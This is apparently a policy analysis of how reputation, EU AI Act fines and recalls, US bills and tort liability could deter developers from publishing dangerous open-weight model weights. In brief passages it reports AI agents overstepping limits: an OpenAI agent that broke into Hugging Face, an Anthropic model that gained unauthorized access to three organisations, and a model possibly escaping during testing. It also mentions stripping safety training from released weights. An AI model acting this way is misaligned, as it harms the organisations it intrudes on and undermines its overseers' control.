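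The gains from a release come in the first days, under the developer's own name. Blame usually comes later, if at all, because somebody has to misuse the model and investigators then have to identify it, by which time it may have been altered and renamed several times. A developer therefore has reason to give this uncertain and distant blame little weight when it estimates *L*.

Reputation also depends on what outsiders can see. King's later research suggests that Responsible Care raised chemical companies' share prices by reducing public concern, although the evidence that it reduced their emissions is weak. An AI developer might similarly satisfy many of its critics by publishing a safety policy with its weights.

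Criticism is more effective against hosted models, because the developer can still change or withdraw them. In November 2022 Meta launched a public demo of Galactica, a model for writing about science. It took the demo down about three days later because users had shown that the model produced convincing nonsense, but the weights stayed available.

### Whether criticism has changed a release

There is no clear case from 2025 or 2026 in which public criticism alone made an open-weight developer keep a finished model private. Several developers kept releasing weights after severe criticism. In January 2025 researchers at Cisco reported that DeepSeek's R1 had failed to block any of the 50 harmful prompts they tried, and DeepSeek published the weights of an updated version in May. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler on the social network X, which caused an international outcry. Six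 weeks later xAI published the weights of an older model, Grok 2.5. Most critics in these two cases were not asking for the weights to stay private, so the examples show only that general disapproval is not enough to prevent a release.

The closest thing to a counterexample is OpenAI's delay of its open-weight model. In July 2025 the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release for more safety tests, explaining that weights can't be pulled back once they are out. OpenAI released the model less than a month later. Fear of criticism may have contributed to the delay, but no particular outcry preceded it, and the company never proposed cancelling the release.

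Meta's record is harder to interpret. Later that July, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, a change of tone after two years of promoting open models. Safety researchers had been asking for such caution, but Meta also had commercial reasons to keep more models to itself, since its Llama 4 models had been poorly received that spring and it was spending heavily on new staff and data centres. In October 2026 it published a large model again, Muse Spark Open. FORSMILE lists Meta's Muse Wonder models, released the same week, as available through the company's own services.

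The most visible effect of criticism was to encourage a release. Critics had mocked OpenAI for years for keeping its language models closed despite its name. On 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek published R1, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source and needed a different strategy. In March, the company announced that it planned to release an open-weight model. The mockery contributed to this change, though DeepSeek's success probably mattered more.

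Critics who want a developer to be more cautious would probably have more success if they made a specific request before the weights are released, such as another month of testing. The developer could agree to that and still gain the users and recruits it hopes to attract, which it could not do if it agreed never to publish. The request would also be more likely to succeed if it came from the developer's own researchers or its largest customers, whom it cannot easily replace.

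## Fines under the European AI Act and US law

Fines are more predictable than a damaged reputation or an official's anger because statutes set a maximum. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of billions of euros for the largest companies. California and New York have passed laws on similar models, with maximum penalties of one to three million dollars per violation. All three laws punish developers for failing to assess, reduce or disclose risks, but none makes publishing the weights of a dangerous model an offence in itself.

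### What the AI Act requires of open-weight developers

While the EU was negotiating the Act, technology companies lobbied to exempt open-source models. Harris (2023) argued in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI* that these models should face the same rules as other high-risk systems. The legislators settled on a narrow exemption. Article 53 of the Act (European Commission) frees open-source developers from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

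The exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models, which are general-purpose models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, though the developer can contest this. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about a third that many. Kimi K3, a much larger model, very probably exceeds the threshold.

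The developer of a systemic-risk model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, though protection from theft serves no purpose once anyone can download the weights. Developers that sign the Act's voluntary code of practice also promise to put a model on the market only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. Özcan and colleagues note that the code emphasizes safeguards before release because open-weight models are so hard to monitor afterward.

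To punish a release, then, the Commission would have to show that the developer had assessed the risks badly or done too little about them. Detection is again a problem because the evidence of how well a company tested its model is in its internal records. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model developers, now has a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

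### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers' duties under the Act began on 2 August 2025, but the power to fine them took effect only on 2 August 2026, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. Moonshot published Kimi K3 six days before that power took effect. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives August 2027 as the start of full enforcement for models on the market before August 2025, which include the original DeepSeek R1.

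The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission asked how they prevent theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor the use of released models. An open-weight developer would have to answer the last question by saying that it mostly can't monitor that use. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

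In October the Commission disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the requests came after an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing.

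As of early December 2026, no fine or recall under these powers had been publicly reported, nor had any case against a developer for publishing weights. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with developers as the preferred first tool, with the formal powers held in reserve. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect.

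Fining an American company could also be expensive for Europe. In December 2025, after the Commission fined the social network X under a different law, the US Trade Representative threatened to impose fees and restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral among the possible targets. A developer would consider this threat when estimating its chance of a fine.

### What a recall can do to published weights

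Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may also ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, publicly raised the possibility of using this power "in extreme cases".

The Act calls this a "request", although people often call it a recall order. A developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply can still be fined. For AI systems, the Act defines a withdrawal as a measure to stop a system from reaching more users, and a recall as one to get it back, take it out of service or disable it. It doesn't define either term separately for models.

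The developer of a hosted model can do all of this in hours, as Anthropic did in June when it switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5. An open-weight developer can delete its own uploads, close its hosted service to Europeans and ask hosting sites to remove copies, but it cannot disable copies on other people's computers. If the Commission demanded that, the developer would have a good argument in court that the demand was disproportionate.

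The power also covers only the supply of models on the EU market, whether paid or free, according to the definition in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*. People elsewhere could go on sharing the weights, and Europeans could download them from abroad.

Re-uploaded copies are another gap, because the Commission can make these requests only to a model's provider. Its July 2025 guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing a model's safety training takes a tiny fraction of that, so a hobbyist who does it and uploads the result would normally fall outside Article 93.

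In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator, acting under data-protection law, ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores. DeepSeek had told the regulator that European law did not apply to it. Italians could still download the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model and run it themselves, which arguably protected their privacy better than using the app.

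A restriction would be far more useful before release. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, so officials may know about it months before anyone can download it. It is less clear whether they could use Article 93 at that stage, because it covers restricting a model's availability on the market and the model would not yet be there. If the courts allowed it, the Commission could keep the weights private. After release, a recall mainly adds to the developer's penalty by taking away its European customers.

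### How large the European fine can be

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For developers with a turnover below 500 million euros, the maximum is therefore 15 million euros.

| Developer | Annual revenue | 3 per cent of revenue | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, at twice its revenue for the first half of 2026 | about $284 million | about $8.5 million | €15 million |
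| Z.ai, at the annual rate it reached in August 2026 | $1.6 billion | $48 million | $48 million |
| Meta, 2025 | about $201 billion | about $6 billion | about $6 billion |

The first two rows are projections, because the Act uses turnover in the preceding financial year. In EU competition law, the same phrase means the year before the decision to fine, not the year before the offence. If the courts read the AI Act the same way, a slow investigation of a fast-growing start-up would raise the maximum fine, which would partly make up for the delay.

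For a start-up, the maximum fine of 15 million euros, or about 17 million dollars, can be large compared with the cost of training. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at 5.6 million dollars, excluding earlier research and experiments, so the maximum fine would be about three times that. Stanford University's AI Index estimated that training Llama 3.1, Meta's largest model of 2024, cost about 170 million dollars. A 6 billion dollar fine for Meta would be about 35 times as much.

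However, whether a fine deters publication depends on how it compares with the developer's gain from publishing, not with the cost of training. The developer has already spent that money when it decides whether to publish, and keeping the weights private will not recover any of it.

Even the maximum fine looks small for Z.ai by that measure. It equals roughly ten days of the company's losses in the first half of 2026. Z.ai was raising 5 billion dollars in September. If its reputation for strong open models brought in 1 per cent of that, the company gained 50 million dollars, about three times the fine. A fine could still hurt a small laboratory without such investors, but most small laboratories in that position can't afford to train a systemic-risk model.

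Meta is a harder case, because its maximum fine is enormous but the actual fine might be much smaller. The Commission must consider the gravity and duration of the offence and keep the fine proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. Earlier European penalties against Meta varied widely:

- In May 2023 the Irish privacy regulator fined Meta 1.2 billion euros for sending Europeans' data to the United States. This was a little over a quarter of the legal maximum.
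- In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta 200 million euros under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. This was less than 2 per cent of the maximum.

Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that publishing is worth 400 million dollars more to Meta than its best alternative. Suppose also that a fine would take two years to impose, about as long as the Commission needed in the case of X, and that a mature company discounts future costs at 10 per cent a year. A fine at a quarter of the maximum, or 1.5 billion dollars, would then deter Meta if it thought the chance of being fined was above about one third. A fine at 2 per cent of the maximum, or 120 million dollars, would not deter it even if the fine were certain.

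These estimates leave out the costs of the investigation. The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page summarizes further rules on outside experts and access to the case file. A large company's lawyers can manage this, but a start-up might find it a serious distraction.

In *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, Rijo (2026) explains that in July 2026 the EU gave the AI Office separate powers, including daily penalties, over AI applications that a company builds on its own model. Daily penalties can push a company to fix a chatbot quickly, but they would make less sense for published weights because the developer cannot end the problem.

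### Developers without a European office

The Act applies to foreign developers that put their models on the EU market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they must first appoint a representative in the EU. Developers of open-source systemic-risk models are not exempt. The representative gives the AI Office a contact but does not guarantee that a fine will be paid, because Article 101 provides for fines on the developer, and the representative may be a small firm with many clients.

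Courts in EU countries can enforce the Commission's fines against a developer's European bank accounts, subsidiaries and other property, and perhaps against money that European customers owe it. Courts in the United States and China generally will not collect another government's fines. A developer whose only connection with Europe is a download page can therefore refuse to pay and lose little except the chance to do business there later.

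Between 2022 and 2024, the privacy regulators of Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company without a European office, about 90 million euros in total. Clearview argued that EU privacy law did not apply to it. In October 2025, the campaign group noyb complained that the company was still largely ignoring the fines, and filed a criminal complaint against its managers in Austria. Criminal liability might be a better deterrent than fines for managers who want to travel to Europe, because the company can't take the penalty for them.

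Fines are easier to enforce against large Chinese companies. Alibaba runs AliExpress, an online shop with millions of European customers, so it could hardly refuse to pay. A fine would be much less of a threat to Moonshot unless it had substantial sales in Europe.

Some developers have used licences to try to keep their models out of the EU. Meta withheld the rights to its multimodal Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 models from individuals and companies based in the EU, and Tencent's licence for several Hunyuan models excludes the EU, Britain and South Korea. Both companies published the weights anyway. European law, including privacy law in Meta's case, seems to have affected who had permission to use these models but not whether the companies released them.

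Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there counts as the model's provider. This protects European customers to some extent, but it shifts the risk of a fine from the developer that chose to publish the model to a company that had no say in that decision.

### Three American state bills

California came close to penalizing dangerous releases directly. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than 100 million dollars and took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. The bill would have forbidden a developer to release such a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least 500 million dollars of damage from a cyberattack.

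The bill's main penalties would have been up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 per cent for a later one. They applied only if the violation had led to death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, so in most cases the developer would have paid long after publishing the model.

A fine linked to training cost grows with the size of the project, and a regulator can estimate computing costs more easily than the gain from a release. But a company that spends 100 million dollars on computing presumably hopes to make more than that from the model. If publishing accounts for even a modest part of the return, the developer can afford a 10 per cent penalty. The formula would also have set low fines for developers that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed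 the bill in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost although smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which focuses on disclosure. It took effect in January 2026 and imposes most of its duties on "large frontier developers", those that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, describe their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report serious safety incidents to the state.

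New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after she and the legislature agreed on changes that brought it close to California's law. The changes removed the ban and cut the fines by 90%. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Maximum penalty | What triggers it | Could publishing itself be an offence? |
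|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed | 10% of training computing cost, then 30% | A violation that causes harm or an imminent threat | Yes, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Missing or false disclosures, unreported incidents, breaking one's own framework | No |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | $10 million, then $30 million | Breaking the release ban or the safety and reporting duties | Yes, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable |
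| RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million, then $3 million | Mainly missing or false reports and disclosures | No |

The final versions of both laws count making weights available as a release, so an open-weight developer must make the same disclosures as a company that hosts its model. A developer that openly described a serious risk, explained why it was releasing the weights anyway and followed its own framework would probably not break either law.

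California's requirement that a company follow its own framework comes closest to a restriction on release. A developer that promised not to publish weights above a certain level of capability and then published them could owe a million dollars. But the developer can change its promise, as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons within 30 days. A cautious company might also promise less from the start because of the law.

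A dispute in February 2026 showed that such promises can be open to interpretation. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required for models with strong hacking skills. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording had been ambiguous. Because GPT-5.3-Codex was a hosted model, OpenAI could still have added safeguards after release.

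The fines would hardly matter to the companies that face them. The maximum fine under SB 53, a million dollars, is less than three minutes of Meta's revenue. A developer that stood to gain 400 million dollars from publishing would be deterred only if it expected at least 400 separate maximum fines. A start-up with less revenue than Z.ai expects to make this year could escape the fines entirely, because it would not count as a large developer. These laws may have more effect through the disclosures they require, since customers, investors and later courts can act on a false or alarming disclosure.

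### The federal bills

As of 4 December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals for stronger rules, none of them law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how they would treat a developer that publishes a model without asking permission.

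Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Publishing the weights without approval would be a violation even if the model turned out to be harmless. The requirement would solve the detection problem that weakens the European and state laws, because a regulator would only have to check whether the developer had approval. But it would also delay many harmless releases, and a developer could challenge it as a restriction on free speech.

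Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. It has no general approval requirement, so a developer could publish any model the government had not already blocked. Officials would have to learn about a model and block it before the upload, because blocking it afterward would face the same difficulties as a European recall. A developer that expected to be blocked would have a reason to publish quickly.

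The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they would probably hear about a planned release in time for officials to block it. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Open-weight models follow the frontier so closely that by then anyone could probably download models much stronger than today's best hosted ones.

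A power to block a release needs a penalty to enforce it, and the size of the fine would matter less if executives could also be imprisoned for defying the government. US courts can already jail people for contempt if they defy a court order. The threat of jail could deter the head of a rich company even if no realistic fine would. It would do little to deter managers at Moonshot or Z.ai, who can stay in China.

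Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a fourth bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, on 24 September 2026, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow civil penalties of up to 250,000 dollars per violation per day.

For an unlawful release of weights, the total of such a daily penalty would depend almost entirely on when the violation ends. If it ended when the developer deleted its own upload, a company could publish the weights one day, delete them the next and owe at most half a million dollars, even though copies kept spreading. If it continued for as long as people could download the model anywhere, the developer would owe up to 91 million dollars a year and have no way to stop the charges. The second reading would deter unlawful releases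 much better, but it would give the developer no reason to cooperate after the release.

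## Liability for harm done with released weights

Anyone harmed by a released model can sue its developer, even if no official is willing to impose a fine. This makes the threat of a penalty more believable, because victims want compensation and have no diplomatic reason to hold back. However, they must prove their case, often wait years for a judgment, and then find assets to collect from.

In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (October 2026), Stanciuc reported that the Trump administration wanted to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, though experts doubted that current law covers agents acting on their own. Published weights raise an older question about when the maker of something useful must pay for what a criminal does with it.

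Suppose a company publishes a model trained to refuse requests for malicious software. A criminal downloads it, trains the refusals away and uses it to write a program that shuts down a hospital group's computers for two weeks. Delays in treatment injure 40 patients, and the group loses $1.5 billion in income. The program also erases files on 200,000 home computers. The criminal cannot pay, so the victims sue the company.

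### The case in an American court

State negligence law would probably decide most of this case. The victims must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused their losses.

American courts generally expect people who create a risk of physical harm to take reasonable care, but are reluctant to hold anyone liable for a stranger's crimes. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns. The AI company would rely on such decisions. The victims could answer that a gun maker cannot supply guns while keeping control of them, whereas the AI company could have hosted its model.

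The company would have difficulty arguing that the misuse was unforeseeable. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also singles out highly motivated malicious users as a concern.

To decide whether the company was careless, a court might use the formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which leaving out a precaution is careless if it would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. *Operational Agency* (2026) points out that an AI system's internal risk assessments can supply the probabilities and losses, which are usually guesswork. Suppose the attack costs everyone 2 billion dollars and publishing the weights made it 5 percentage points more likely, for an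 expected loss of 100 million dollars. If keeping the weights private would have cost the company and its users 400 million dollars, publishing them was not careless. However, if a 10 million dollar safety measure would have halved the added risk, skipping it was careless because it would have prevented 50 million dollars in expected harm.

Causation is harder to prove. The leading open-weight models are so close in ability that a criminal who used one might have done the same harm with another, in which case the release arguably made no difference. A deliberate crime can also break the legal connection between a careless act and the harm, unless the act was careless because it risked such a crime.

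After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, victims sued a maker of ammonium nitrate, the fertilizer in the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected their claim in 1998, partly because few people had the skills and materials to build such a bomb. In 2003, Judge Alvin Hellerstein let victims of the attacks of 11 September 2001 proceed against Boeing on the theory that its cockpit doors were too easy to break through, since a secure door is supposed to keep hijackers out. The model in the hospital case resembles the fertilizer if the criminal contributed a lot of skill, but it is more like the cockpit door if it did most of the work the crime required and its safeguards were removed in an afternoon.

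The company's licence would not help it much. Open-weight licences typically supply the model "as is" and disclaim liability. This may defeat a claim by a business that accepted the terms, but the patients never agreed to them. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes that a contract can also include an indemnity, a promise by one side to cover the other's liability. An indemnity could be valuable from a large company that builds on the model, but not from a criminal. A licence term that forbids hacking might hurt the company's defence by showing that the company foresaw hacking.

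Even if the patients won, the hospital group might recover nothing for its lost income, because American courts seldom award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases between strangers.

### Lawsuits so far

There seems to be no decided or pending case in which victims sued a developer over harm somebody else did with its published weights. The best-known lawsuits over open-weight models concern copyright. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled for Meta against authors whose books the company had used to train Llama. That November the High Court in London held that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image model, were not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs.

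Courts have gone further in imposing liability for hosted services. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June 2026 German ruling that held Google liable for its AI search summaries because they express Google's own business activity. This reasoning does not apply well to a downloaded model, which someone else runs for their own purposes.

### The case under European product liability law

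The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Kimi K3 and other models already on the European market remain under the 1985 rules, which do not make clear whether software is a product.

The new directive covers software, including AI systems, whether customers download it or use it online. Victims must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused their damage, but they need not prove carelessness. The directive does not cover information, such as e-books or source code. It would probably still cover a model that is ready to run, even if the developer argued that a file of weights is only information.

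The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A university or a group of volunteers that uploads a model would normally be exempt. Moonshot's next model is a harder case, since the company gives away its weights but also sells access to its models. Under the directive's preamble, posting software on an open repository does not count as supplying it to the market unless it happens in the course of a commercial activity. The preamble treats charging a price as commercial, but also recognises that free products can have a business character. A free download that advertises a paid service could therefore be covered by the directive. A model with a restrictive licence may not count as open-source.

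In the hospital case, the two sides would dispute whether removable safeguards are a defect. Manufacturers are not liable for defects that probably arose after they supplied the product, so the company would argue that its model was safe until the criminal altered it. The patients would reply that the safeguards were easy to remove from the start. If the court agreed with the patients, the criminal's part in the attack would not reduce the company's liability. The preamble illustrates this rule with the example of a third party who exploits a security hole.

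Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it commercially becomes its manufacturer. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, therefore expects the directive to apply to companies that deploy modified models. However, where safety rules set no other threshold, a change counts as substantial only if the original manufacturer did not foresee it in its risk assessment. A developer that described the removal of safeguards in its risk assessment might therefore find it harder to shift responsibility to whoever removed them.

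The directive compensates only people, not companies, and excludes purely financial losses.

| Loss in the hospital case | US negligence law | EU product liability |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' injuries | Possible, if the crime does not break the causal link | Yes, if the model was defective and not exempt |
| Hospital group's lost income | Usually not | No |
| Files on home computers | Uncertain | Yes, on the same conditions, unless the files were for work |

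A court can order a developer to disclose evidence. If the technology makes it too difficult for the victim to prove that there was a defect or that it caused the damage, the court must presume that point once the victim has shown it is likely. The victim still has to identify the manufacturer.

If a manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can also sue its importer or authorised representative. If the courts decide that the representative required by the AI Act counts as an authorised representative for this purpose, that representative could owe the damages itself. A small firm would probably demand insurance or a large deposit before agreeing to represent a developer outside the EU.

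Victims can also sue for negligence under national law, which varies by country. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, and reports renewed calls for legislation.

### The judgment-proof problem

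Even a victim who wins in court can collect no more than the developer is able to pay. A defendant is "judgment-proof" if the assets a court can reach are too small to cover the harm it causes. In 1986 Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analyzed how this weakens the incentive to be careful.

Suppose a developer has 2 billion dollars of reachable assets, and publishing its model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing 500 billion dollars of harm. The expected harm is 5 billion dollars. The developer can lose at most 2 billion, so it expects to pay only 20 million, or 0.4 per cent of the expected harm. If publishing is worth 400 million dollars more to it than its best alternative, as in the earlier examples, it will publish. Its expected payment would match that gain only if it had 40 billion dollars of reachable assets.

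Even 20 million dollars is too high, because victims may lose or wait years to collect. If they had a one in four chance of winning and the case took five years, a developer that discounts future payments at 25 per cent a year would value the threat of liability at about 1.6 million dollars.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for compensation to be feasible. Weil therefore proposes that courts charge developers for this risk by adding punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, in smaller cases where something much worse could have happened.

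Suppose the developer above also has a 50 per cent chance of a near miss, an attack that uses its model and does 10 million dollars of damage. Its expected payment for the catastrophe is 4.98 billion less than the expected harm. To make up the difference, a court would have to award nearly 10 billion in punitive damages after the near miss. The developer can pay only 2 billion, but a 50 per cent chance of losing that has an expected cost of 1 billion, which is more than the 400 million it would gain by publishing. If the chance of a near miss were only 10 per cent, the expected cost would be 200 million and the developer would publish.

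Such awards would need a change in the law. American courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the actual damages would be constitutional. An award of the developer's whole $2 billion for an attack that did $10 million in damage would be 200 times the actual damages.

Another objection is that companies might work hard to prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings while doing little about the larger danger. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepted that this was a potential problem and proposed basing punitive damages heavily on how far precautions against the smaller harm also reduce the catastrophic risk. A developer of open weights has less opportunity to suppress the warnings, because the accidents happen on other people's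 computers, but it has a strong incentive not to help investigators trace them to its model.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, which are already subject to strict liability in American law. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* questions whether negligence law is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents will harm third parties.

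Under strict liability, the hospital's patients would not have to prove carelessness. The criminal's role would still be an obstacle, because the traditional strict liability rule for dangerous activities does not clearly extend to deliberate crimes by others. American courts have also generally refused to apply it to gun sales.

Strict liability can give a judgment-proof developer less incentive to be careful than negligence law does. Suppose 15 million dollars of testing would halve the chance of the 500 billion dollar disaster. Under strict liability, the testing reduces the developer's expected payment from 20 million to 10 million, which is less than the testing costs. Under negligence law, if a court would require the testing, a developer that does it owes nothing and saves the whole 20 million. Shavell found that negligence law generally works better than strict liability for defendants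 with limited assets, provided courts know what precautions to require.

### Compulsory insurance

A law could require a developer to insure a model before publishing it. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) describes a version in Weil's framework where the required cover rises with the model's potentially dangerous capabilities. If the developer above had to buy 50 billion dollars of cover, the insurer would expect to pay out 500 million dollars and would charge more than that. The premium would exceed the developer's gain from publishing, and the developer would have to pay it before release. Requiring a deposit would also make the developer pay before release.

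Insurers might not offer a policy for 50 billion dollars at any price. US nuclear operators must buy about 500 million dollars of private cover per site and share the cost of larger accidents, up to a total of about 16 billion dollars. An AI developer that could not find the required cover would effectively be banned from publishing weights.

Insurers usually price risks from thousands of similar past claims, but no such record exists for open-weight models. They could still be useful as inspectors, since an insurer that might lose 50 billion dollars would want to run its own tests on the model.

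### The SAFE AI draft and other bills

The draft SAFE AI Act includes liability for models' unintended actions, a provision that *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls ambitious. It fits the case of the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face better than the hospital attack, which the criminal intended. The hospital attack's victims would have to argue that an action counts as unintended if the developer did not want it. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls the proposal a floor that states can build on, so victims might do better under a stronger state law.

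Other proposals come closer to the hospital case:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.
- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported.
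- The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft, would give developers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). This could overcome the argument that gun makers won with in New York.

### Foreign developers and untraceable models

| Remedy | Would it reach Moonshot or Z.ai? | Must someone trace the harm to one model? |
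|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages | Mainly through property outside China | Yes, even for small attacks that get little investigation |
| Strict liability | Mainly through property outside China | Yes |
| Compulsory insurance | Only if they need access to the market | Yes for a payout, though the developer owes the premium anyway |
| SAFE AI draft | Mainly through property outside China | Yes |

An American court could order Moonshot to pay damages if the company had strong enough ties to the United States, such as paying customers there. Chinese courts have occasionally enforced American judgments, but would be much less likely to enforce an award of billions in punitive damages against a leading Chinese AI company. An insurance requirement could also apply to hosting sites and businesses that use the model, but Moonshot could still publish the weights from China without insurance.

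The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would sometimes let victims sue a model's deployer instead of its developer, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* summary. That would help someone harmed by an American business running a Chinese model. It would not help in the hospital case, because the criminal deployed the model.

Tracing the harm to a particular model may be just as difficult. Police who seize a criminal's computer might find the weights on it, but an attacker who is never caught may leave only a malicious program that any of several models could have written. With a downloaded model, the developer has no logs to search. The weights may also come from a copy that several people have altered, or the criminal may have used different models for different parts of the attack.

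American courts have sometimes helped victims who cannot identify the culprit. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let a woman sue several makers of a drug her mother had taken, with each maker liable in proportion to its share of the market. The makers had sold essentially the same drug. Open-weight models differ in what they can do and how well their safeguards hold up, so a court would struggle to divide the blame by number of downloads.

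### Whether open developers should have a liability shield

Some people would rather protect open developers from these lawsuits. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a developer can always apply stronger safeguards to a closed model than to an open one. If courts used closed models as the standard of reasonable care, every open-weight release could look careless. The paper also warns that victims tend to sue the richest company rather than the most culpable one, and that judges and juries without AI expertise would write the industry's first real safety standards.

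Another argument for a liability shield is economic. A developer that gives its weights away receives only a small part of the benefit to researchers and businesses. If it had to pay for all the harm, it might withhold models that do far more good than harm. A shield would have a precedent in the 2005 law in which Congress protected gun makers and sellers from most suits over criminal misuse of their products.

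Proposed liability shields for AI usually come with conditions. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would give developers limited protection from liability in exchange for disclosures about their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. Gomes discusses Wong's proposal for shields that vary with a model's risk.

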